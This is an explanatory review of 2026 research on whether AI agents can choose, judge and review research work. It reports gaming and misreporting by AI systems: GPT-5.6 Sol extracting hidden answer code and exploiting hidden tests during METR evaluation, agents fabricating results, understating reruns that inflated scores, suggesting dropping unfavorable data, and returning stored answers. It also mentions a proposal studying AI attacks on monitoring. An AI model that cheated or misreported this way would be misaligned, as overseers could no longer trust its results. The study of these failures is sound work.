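That run also bears on a disagreement among the collaborators. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. If lock-in were the whole problem, handing the project to a fresh copy of the agent might solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol kept moving between hypotheses and still found nothing new, which suggests that something else is also wrong. However, one run with a badly managed budget is weak evidence.

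How the logs are interpreted depends partly on who reads them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for considering recursive self-improvement unlikely to happen soon, and that this could influence their work. They recruited collaborators with other views and want to include outright opponents of their view in future studies. They also plan to repeat the evaluations regularly.

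The next round is meant to cover more papers and use GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest evidence on the newest models is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. These were ordinary work tasks, so a model could fall short on them for reasons that have little to do with running a week-long project.

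## Can AI models tell which research is worth doing?

The agents in the shadow evaluations started from questions that researchers had already spent months on, so they never had to decide whether those questions were worth pursuing. People still make that decision at Anthropic. The ideal test of whether a model could make it would be to have the model pick some projects and experts pick others, carry out all of them, and wait a few years to see which mattered, but that would take too much time and money.

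Researchers only carry out the proposals they accept, so they rarely learn what the rejected ones would have produced. Even a finished project may take years to show its value, for example when a disappointing optimizer gives somebody the idea for a much better one. Experts who read the same proposals also disagree about them. Tests of research taste therefore need a stand-in for a proposal's worth, such as experts' preferences, citations or experimental results, and the choice affects how good the models look.

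### Comparing models with experts

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used experts' preferences about AI safety research. They started with 93 human-written proposals for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some of their own. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks by an AI system that secretly works against its developers' monitoring. One proposal was to measure whether the system attacks more successfully when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

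Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored each one from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal, six alone and four in discussion.

Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. The first five rows of the table cover proposals written for the same question.

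| Preferences | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |
| Final benchmark | 77% |

Discussion raised agreement only when a researcher came out of it strongly confident. Baig and colleagues therefore kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the total to 92 pairs.

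Most of these pairs contain proposals for different questions, and often no second researcher had scored both. To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone outside the original discussion. The same proposal scored higher 77 percent of the time.

They then tested 19 models on the same pairs. Fable 5 did best, with 60 percent, followed by Kimi K3 with 59 percent. Opus 5 scored 51 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 48 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41 percent. Someone flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs would average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/92) ≈ 5.2 points. The best of 19 independent coin-flippers would score almost 60 percent on average, so the top score alone is weak evidence that Fable 5 has any of the experts' taste.

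Better evidence comes from varying how much Fable 5 reasoned before answering. When it compared two proposals, its accuracy rose from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort. The same increase in effort raised its accuracy from 46 to 58 percent when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. Both formats use the same 92 pairs, though, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

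Baig and colleagues found two errors that help explain the low scores. One was sensitivity to the order of the two proposals. When they swapped the proposals, the probability each model gave changed by an average of up to 25 percentage points, though Fable 5's changed by only about 4. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, because models also gave different answers when shown a pair again in the same order. The published scores average over both orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worse.

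The other error was giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The scoring guide told both people and models not to focus on this. But when two proposals shared a question, 42 percent of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on shared-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though with only 18 such pairs, that is about three pairs. Still, the error makes sense for models trained to follow instructions, since an assistant should answer the question it gets. A researcher choosing a project also has to notice when a proposal that follows the question less closely is more interesting.

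The models also seem to have had useful information that they didn't use. In a separate experiment, Baig and colleagues asked the models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. Opus 4.8's answers about novelty had a correlation of 0.51 with the experts' preferences but almost none with its own. Its own preferences correlated with its answers about importance (0.74), which had little correlation with the experts' preferences (0.09).

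### What agreement with experts means

TASTE tests whether a model's choices match experts' preferences in cases that at least one expert found clear. It can't show whether the model picks projects that would succeed, because nobody has carried out the 135 proposals. Across all the proposals, before any discussion or filtering, the experts agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time.

That doesn't mean they were guessing. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each expert finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

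agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53 percent corresponds to p ≈ 0.62, and agreement of 77 percent to p ≈ 0.87. On these assumptions, a model with perfect judgment would match the final labels only about 87 percent of the time. But the independence assumption is doubtful, because the ten researchers came from two organizations and may share blind spots. If they do, they would agree more often than they are right.

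Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from transcripts of the experts' discussions by their main cause. About a third arose because someone misread the text, the text was confusing, or someone didn't know about earlier work. More time might resolve these disagreements. Another 44 percent were differences of judgment about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, or about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

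The gap between Fable 5 (60 percent) and the experts (77 percent) is also uncertain, because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and four proposals appear ten times each. Without those four proposals, the estimate for experts falls to 70 percent and Fable 5's score rises to 62 percent, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. The experts had also discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model answered alone. The result therefore shows only that models agreed with confident experts less often than other experts did after a short discussion.

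Models can write better proposals than these scores might suggest. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two AI-written proposals to the same fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last, but the other ranked 37th out of 74. People had picked both from a batch of 40, so the trial is weak evidence about whether a model could have found the better one itself.

The newest models Baig and colleagues tested came out in July 2026. No TASTE scores for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra seem to have appeared since.

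### Citations, later papers and novelty

TastyBench, a smaller test from 2025, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, as a stand-in for taste. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by their citation velocity over 15 months. A model reads short descriptions of the methods, without results, and repeatedly picks the better of two projects. The model's taste score is the correlation between the ranking its choices imply and the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly.

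Citations can be counted without asking an expert. But fashionable topics and well-known authors also attract more of them, and a description of the method doesn't reveal these factors. The test covers only papers that had at least 20 citations, so it leaves out the many ideas that researchers sensibly dropped.

Another method is to compare a model's proposals with what researchers do next. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers from 2026. The models matched the research communities in broad direction but were far behind in concrete approaches. A proposal that matches no later paper could still be good, since the model might have seen a direction that everyone else missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts compare such proposals with human papers that the models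 hadn't anticipated. The experts, who didn't know which were which, judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) similarly had eight models choose among possible next steps for existing research, though on a smaller scale. The models often preferred a different direction from the one the authors had recommended. Some of these choices depended on the order of the options, but others were stable and recurred across models, which suggests a consistent difference in taste.

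Novelty should be easier to judge than worth, because ideas can be compared with earlier literature. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models, from GPT-5.1 to Claude Opus 4.6, judge novelty. They used accepted papers that reviewers for a leading machine learning conference had praised as original, and rejected papers whose originality reviewers had disputed. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas from only the name of a research area, and assumed these were less novel than the praised papers. An expert checked 30 pairs of a praised paper's idea and a generated one, mostly pairs that the best model had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time, according to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*

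Small changes to the instructions had large effects. In one version, the judge was told that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and had to pick the novel one. Another version left out the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. On pairs of one human and one AI-written idea, switching from the first version to the second cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50 percent. Its verdict changed on 55.8 percent of the pairs. Some verdicts may have changed to a tie, which the study counts as a failure. Even if some of the novelty labels are wrong, two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

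The same change lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 7 points on pairs of human-written papers, while Opus 4.6's score fell by 21. A developer who tested both judges on human-written papers would therefore have picked GPT-5.4, which later failed on AI-written ideas. More reasoning and access to related papers did not consistently improve the results. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but dismissed it as obvious after reading separate papers on each concept.

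These results matter because developers use such judges to select ideas and to compare the systems that generate them. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model with these judges, changing the prompt shifted the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. The judges' errors may also favor AI-written work. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* that AI judges rated AI-written research questions as highly novel, while experts preferred the questions behind real papers.

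### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

An idea that doesn't work may still be worth testing, but a researcher who could predict results would waste far fewer experiments. Predictions are also easier to score than preferences, because someone can check them by running the experiment.

People aren't very good at telling which research is worth doing. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts which of two research ideas, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, would do better on a set of benchmarks. Each answer combined the views of five experts. The experts were right on 48.9 percent of 45 difficult pairs, no better than guessing, and a language-model system built for the task beat them. The pairs were few and difficult, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. Still, if experts often can't tell which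 method will work, a model's judgment of a proposal isn't necessarily wrong because it differs from theirs.

In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) reports that frontier models predicted experimental results with 14 to 26 percent accuracy, compared with about 20 percent for experts. The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their predictions were reliable. They got 80 percent right on the questions they considered most predictable and 5 percent on those they considered impossible to predict. An agent needs to judge the reliability of its predictions to decide which experiments it can safely skip.

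Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* Three models proposed changes to working programs for eight past Kaggle competitions and carried them out, which gave 269 usable results. Five models predicted the new score from the current program, its score and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall in 82 percent of cases. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

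This would already be useful for choosing among many ideas. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, then on average

gain from the top-ranked idea ≈ √R² × gain from the best idea

where both gains are relative to the average idea. If the best idea would improve a score by 10 points more than the average one, Opus 5.5's first choice would improve it by about 7. Kimi K3, with an R² of 0.13, would get less than 4.

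Real research is probably harder to predict. To get a wide range of results, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, while an agent normally chooses among ideas that are all meant to help. The winning methods for old Kaggle competitions are also widely known. Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. Every model underestimated large changes, so an agent that relied on these forecasts might undervalue its most promising ideas. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether Opus 5.5 predicts better than an expert.

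Training on past experiments may help more than general ability. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict what a machine learning program will print, including error messages. It was right for 77.9 percent of new programs, while the best general-purpose model tested was right for 41.1 percent. Much of this skill is predicting crashes, which saves computing time but doesn't help anyone choose a research question.

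### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

The strongest evidence that models have research taste comes from a test in which somebody else picks the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight machine learning problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A fixed agent, running on Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison much. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one H100. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

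compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs / GPU-hours the model needs

to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. In other words, it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert, and its average run cost $282 compared with $9,123 for the experts.

Nobody has published a TASTE score for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5 has been tested on both TasteVal and TASTE. It was about level with the experts on four of the TasteVal problems, with a multiplier of 1.12, and scored 51 percent on TASTE. This might mean that models are better at choosing experiments than at choosing projects. However, the tests also differ in feedback, since a model in TasteVal can try an experiment, see the score and revise its approach, while in TASTE it has to judge from a page of text.

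Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the feedback matters by hiding the scoring method and the validation data on those four problems. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts also weren't tested under these conditions, so they might have slowed down just as much. Opus 5 usually built its own test from public data, chosen as a guess at what the hidden data looked like.

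*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how well 14 models choose between alternative paths in long tasks. They averaged about 51 percent on research choices, close to chance. On engineering choices they averaged 58.1 percent for one kind of question and 35.9 percent for another, so research choices weren't consistently harder. These averages include several small models, so the strongest models may have better judgment than the averages suggest.

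A political science study separates the value of a research question from the quality of the design more cleanly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with summaries of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. They judged how convincingly each design would answer its question and, separately, how much the answer would teach us. Almost all the models released in 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design, but most of them still lost on the value of the question.

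The human graders did not consistently agree on the value of the questions, though. Hall and Myers suggest that there may be no objective quality for a model to match, and that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. Some of the disagreement may instead have come from quick reading and unclear cases. In the TASTE results, experts also agreed little more than half the time at first, and agreement rose once they had talked and set aside the cases they were unsure of.

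## Can AI systems tell whether a result is sound?

Judging whether a result is sound involves three tasks. Researchers have to check that the experiment was valid, because an invalid one has no bearing on the question. They also have to check whether the result supports the claim in the draft or only a weaker one. Once the paper is finished, colleagues have to look for both problems in work they didn't do themselves. An AI agent could be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, and researchers have tested all three.

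### Noticing that an experiment is invalid

Data leakage is a common way to spoil a machine learning experiment. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) describes it as building a model with information about the answer that nobody would legitimately have when making a real prediction.

Suppose an agent wants to predict which hospital patients will return within a month. It has records of 40 past patients, half of whom returned, and 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each. Unknown to the agent, each fact was set by a coin flip, so no model using these facts can predict the outcome better than chance.

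The agent first searches 1,000 facts across all 40 patient records for the one that best matches the outcome. An average fact matches 20 patients, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.25) ≈ 3.2, and the best of the 1,000 matches about 30. The agent then sets aside 20 patients as a test and reports how well the chosen fact predicts their outcomes. The fact will predict about 15 of the 20 correctly, or 75 percent, because the agent chose it partly for matching those same patients. If the agent had set aside the test patients before searching, the best fact would have matched about 17 of the other 20 patients but only about 10 of the test patients, or 50 percent.

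*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) gives a similar example of working code that reports an accuracy of 0.76 on random data. Leakage tends to raise the score because the leaked information is about the answers. An agent that tried both procedures and kept the higher-scoring one would therefore keep the wrong one. *LeakBench* (2026), a test for agents that build clinical prediction models, treats this as a form of reward hacking, although the agent is allowed to use the data and the scoring program works as designed.

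SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (October 2026) examined 220 data science tasks and found that most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation. Stronger models and more complex scaffolds didn't solve the problem. Some leaks barely change the score, so a single failure doesn't necessarily ruin a result, but the reported accuracy can't show which failures matter.

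People make the same mistakes. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) examined papers on predicting civil wars. Every paper that claimed complex machine learning models outperformed older statistical ones failed to reproduce because of leakage, and nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. Such errors are also widespread in published data science code, so agents have had many flawed examples to learn from.

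In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested for a wider range of flaws. They took experiment designs from highly rated machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw, typically by changing about 2 percent of the text. The flaw might be an unfair comparison or a measure that doesn't match the claim. A model had to pick the sounder design from each of 1,858 pairs. It saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25 percent. Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent, and the older Opus 4.6 scored 43 percent.

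Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the test. Reviewers with graduate training checked a sample of the pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86 percent of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. The share was 66 percent among the checked pairs that three strong models had all failed.

When models chose the flawed design, they had often noticed the flaw but given it too little weight. They favored designs that looked more specific, more open or more conventional. One model preferred a design that leaked some information about the answers, on the grounds that the design disclosed the leak. Telling models that one of the designs had a flaw raised their accuracy on a harder subset, so they could find more problems than they normally acted on.

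A researcher checking a new plan has no sound version to compare it with. When models scored each design separately, Opus 5 gave the sound version a higher score than the flawed one 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse this way than when comparing the two designs directly. Nobody measured how well unaided people do on this test, so the results don't show whether models lag behind researchers.

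### Claiming no more than the data support

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered the evidence in tasks to test whether agents would follow it. Some versions of a task had data that supported a different answer, and others lacked the relevant evidence. Agents often gave the original answer anyway. But when the researchers replaced the gene names in ten tasks with meaningless codes, the same agents followed the altered data. They could analyze the data, but had apparently been relying on what they already knew about the genes.

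A careful biologist might also distrust a dataset that contradicted a well-known result, but would report the conflict. New research often has no established answer to check against, and an agent that reports what it expected to find would miss the surprising results that make an experiment worth running.

When evidence was missing, agents running in Claude Code gave the original answer less than half as often if they had the option to say that the data were insufficient. Their accuracy on intact data stayed the same. Some overclaiming may therefore come from tasks that don't offer this option.

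The user can also push an agent toward a stronger claim. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help a company compare versions of its product. Users wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested removing readings from unfavorable days. Agents also make it very cheap to check another measure or time window. If a product change has no effect, and each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

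1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

Agents can also misdescribe what they did. In InnovationEval, they barely mentioned the reruns that had inflated their scores. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyzes the integrity checks on the 135 papers in Welleck's test. A paper's description did not match its code in 52 percent of the relevant checks, and 38 percent of checks on the origin of numbers failed. Failures were rarer in checks for selective reporting (5 percent) and hard-coded values (1 percent). Most of these papers described roughly what the agent had done but got some details wrong.

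GPT-6 Astra failed none of the checks that compared papers with their code, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16 percent, and Opus 5.5 failed 28 percent. The other six agents failed between 56 and 84 percent. So at least one recent model can describe its own work accurately, though none of its papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. Accurate reporting seems to be improving separately from the quality of the research.

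### Reviewing a finished paper

A reviewer who sees only a well-written paper may be unable to detect these mismatches. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using a system called ResearchArena. Three coding agents each made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision. In each attempt, the agent chose an idea, ran experiments, and wrote and revised a paper, with only brief guidelines. This produced 117 papers.

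An AI system called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored every paper from the text alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper, its files and its reviews.

Reviewers who saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The human average weights accepted and rejected papers by the conference's acceptance rate. Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers could also open the files.

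| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan and execution differ | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The human inspection found three main failures. The first was fabricated results, which Zhang and colleagues define broadly to include invented numbers, baselines the agent never ran, settings that differ from the code, and references with wrong details. Second, many experiments were underpowered, with too little data, too few models or too few repeated runs to support a conclusion. The third failure was a mismatch between plan and execution, such as a promised comparison the agent never ran.

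Codex had the fewest false claims partly because it attempted less. It planned 5.7 experiments per project, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often called its papers pilot studies. When Codex used newer, faster processors to repeat the eight areas that need graphics processors, its average score from the reviewers with file access was 4.26, no better than before.

The drop in scores doesn't measure the effect of the files alone, because the reviewers changed too. The agents also didn't review any human papers with their code and logs, and some of those papers would probably have lost points as well. The mismatches are stronger evidence, because people checked the reported numbers against the output files. Zhang and colleagues judged that no paper reached the standard of a leading conference.

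The paper-only reviewer wasn't good at judging human-written papers either. Its average score was 5.59 for papers ICLR had accepted and 5.34 for those it had rejected. If the scores follow bell curves with the reported spread, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60 percent of the time. Human reviewers' scores for the two groups differed by 1.52 points, but those scores had helped decide which papers got in, so the comparison favors the human reviewers.

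Both kinds of AI reviewer also credited papers for reporting negative results honestly, which human reviewers would not count as a strength. Honesty is worth rewarding, but an agent could exploit this tendency by running a small experiment that finds nothing and describing its limits carefully.

A reviewer with access to the records can still miss the problem. In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), three auditors running on GPT-5.6 Sol checked a report against the full record of the work. All three missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it, which is much the same error as in the hospital example. The evidence was in the record, but scattered across separate experiments.

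### How cheating changes a measurement

People who test AI models also have to judge whether results are sound. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

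The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures. That may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. If nobody had noticed the cheating, the attempts would have counted as successes, and the model would have appeared to have a time horizon at least 24 times as long as under the usual rule. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

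Some cases are hard to classify even with access to the code. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to search for a good way to correct errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search, which may well have produced the answer. But the program returned a stored answer unless someone changed a setting, and the evaluation never changed it, so the score measured a lookup rather than the search.

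### Can a model recognize work it can't improve?

Judging work is sometimes easier than producing it, so a model may recognize a bad experiment without being able to design a better one. Researchers call this difference in ability the generator–verifier gap. The shadow evaluations seemed to show such a gap, because the agents' own referees raised many of the same objections as the experts, but the agents still couldn't produce a good paper.

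*SciNav* (2026) examined about 20 scientific coding tasks that an agent had failed. The agent never produced a correct solution in 84 percent of them, and it produced one but failed to pick it in only 16 percent. But *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found that agents struggled to judge their own work when they had no clear measure of success. In six of eight trials they didn't submit their best solution, and in four they submitted something worse than their first attempt.

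If models can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use the judging to improve the research. The simplest way is to have an agent propose many experiments and keep those that a reviewer accepts. Suppose a share q of the proposals are sound, and the reviewer accepts a share a of the sound ones and a share b of the unsound ones. Then

share of accepted proposals that are sound = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

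If 10 percent of proposals are sound, and a reviewer accepts 80 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones, then 31 percent of the accepted proposals are sound, about three times the original share. If the reviewer accepts only 5 percent of the unsound ones, 64 percent of the accepted proposals are sound.

Reinforcement learning could go further and train the agent to produce more of what the reviewer accepts. The reviewer would then provide a score for work that no test or benchmark can grade. The trained agent could also produce better candidates for the next round. But training would also teach the agent to exploit the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer mistakes added detail for rigor, as some models did in the *Tampered ML* comparisons, the agent may learn to add detail to flawed designs. A reviewer that misses leakage would reward it, because leakage inflates the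 reported results.

A reviewer can look accurate even if it can't tell good work from bad. A program that rejected everything would have been right about all 135 papers in Welleck's test and both papers in the main shadow evaluations. A reviewer's usefulness depends on how much more often it accepts good work than bad, which is a − b in the formula above. Zhang and colleagues judged from the Stanford reviewer's comments that it had in effect accepted 76 percent of the papers ICLR accepted and 52 percent of those ICLR rejected, a difference of 24 points.

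Making an AI reviewer stricter doesn't necessarily make it much better at telling defective work from correct work. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a stricter rule led an AI auditor to flag 26.8 percentage points more of the defective scientific programs, but also 12.5 points more of the correct ones. Each group had only 56 programs, so both figures are uncertain, and some of the supposedly defective programs may have been correct.

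A grader that rejects every attempt is useless for training, because a method like GRPO can't learn when every score is zero. Partial credit can help. In Welleck's test, all nine agents scored zero on the main measure, but the share of criteria each agent met still separated the better agents from the worse ones.

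## Why do some research skills lag, and are they catching up?

Models may judge research poorly because that judgment is hard to score during training. Research also gives them little feedback to learn from, the tasks are long, and testers may use the wrong prompts or scaffolds. It matters which explanation is right, because a better scaffold could close a gap within weeks, while a shortage of finished projects to learn from could last for years.

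### Rewards for code and for research directions

Suppose a developer uses GRPO to train a model to write a function that returns the median of a list. The training software runs each program the model writes on tests, such as checking that [3, 1, 2] gives 2 and [4, 1, 3, 2] gives 2.5. A program earns a reward of 1 only if it passes every test. A program that takes a middle element of the sorted list passes the first test but fails the second, so it earns 0. Scoring takes seconds and needs no human judgment once somebody has written the tests.

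Suppose the model has to choose whether a team should spend three months on a new optimizer or on cleaner training data. To compute a reward in the same way, the developer would have to carry out both projects, probably several times each, because a good choice can still fail through bad luck or bad execution. Scoring the choice by expert opinion or citations, as tests of taste do, would take less work, but the model would then learn to please experts or attract citations.

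METR's latest results fit this explanation. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements and added tasks that require judgment (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, these tasks differ from coding in many ways besides lacking a test.

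### Mathematics as a test case

In the autumn of 2026, models solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, which suggests that a lack of creativity alone doesn't explain why they struggle with new machine learning methods. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a computer can check one written in a formal language such as Lean.

One of these results concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on October 16 an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that needs fewer steps, producing 14 million tokens with no human input.

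OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis independently, and Lean confirmed a slightly weaker version of its result. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time, which apart from minor factors is

2^(K · n · log log n / √log n)

for some constant K. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c.

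However, a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm with this running time just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the algorithm has no practical use. Its importance is theoretical, because many other results depended on the hypothesis, and people had established that importance long before the models started work.

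Checking also makes a low success rate tolerable. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. Its AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). If a checker never accepts a false proof, every proof it accepts is sound, however many attempts fail. But if an agent proposed ten research directions and one was good, somebody would have to do a lot of work to find out which.

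It is less clear how creative the proofs are. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who said in May of an earlier result that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had made little progress on that problem because they believed the conjecture was true, while the model refuted it. An agent with a reliable checker can try directions that look unpromising, so it may not need much taste.

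In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch writes that after OpenAI found a way to multiply n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, he expected either a further improvement or a long pause. Instead, OpenAI proved that no faster method exists, an outcome he had never considered. This is strong evidence against a general lack of creativity, but it doesn't show that models can choose good questions, since mathematicians had posed these problems. Quanta Magazine reports that people at OpenAI also directed 10,000 agents toward one famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

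Apart from the quality of its checks, mathematics also differs from machine learning because a model can attempt a proof without running an experiment and can learn from a large written record. Clark raised the possibility that mathematics and computer science are exceptions, unusually well suited to AI invention. A score seems to help most when it is exact and takes little compute to obtain. The agents in InnovationEval had a score, but it was noisy and took a lot of compute, and they fell far short of SDPO.

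### Learning from few attempts

Even when a research decision has a measurable outcome, there are few outcomes to learn from. Suppose one way of choosing projects succeeds 20 percent of the time and another 30 percent. For the difference to reach two standard errors, each needs about

4 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² = 148 projects.

If each attempt takes three months, one team would need 37 years to make the roughly 150 attempts it takes to test one of them. A model learning to program can make that many attempts in minutes.

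Papers don't fill the gap, because researchers mostly publish what worked. The training data in papers includes a lot about Adam and Muon but little about the optimizers that people tried for a week and dropped. But human researchers don't see 148 projects either. They learn from intermediate results and colleagues, so an AI system that learned well from a few attempts might not need a huge record.

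Epoch AI tested that ability with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness and pursuing objectives, 21 of which count toward the score. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes the first results, from July. Agents played the opening part of the game up to 30 times, could keep notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. Scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20.

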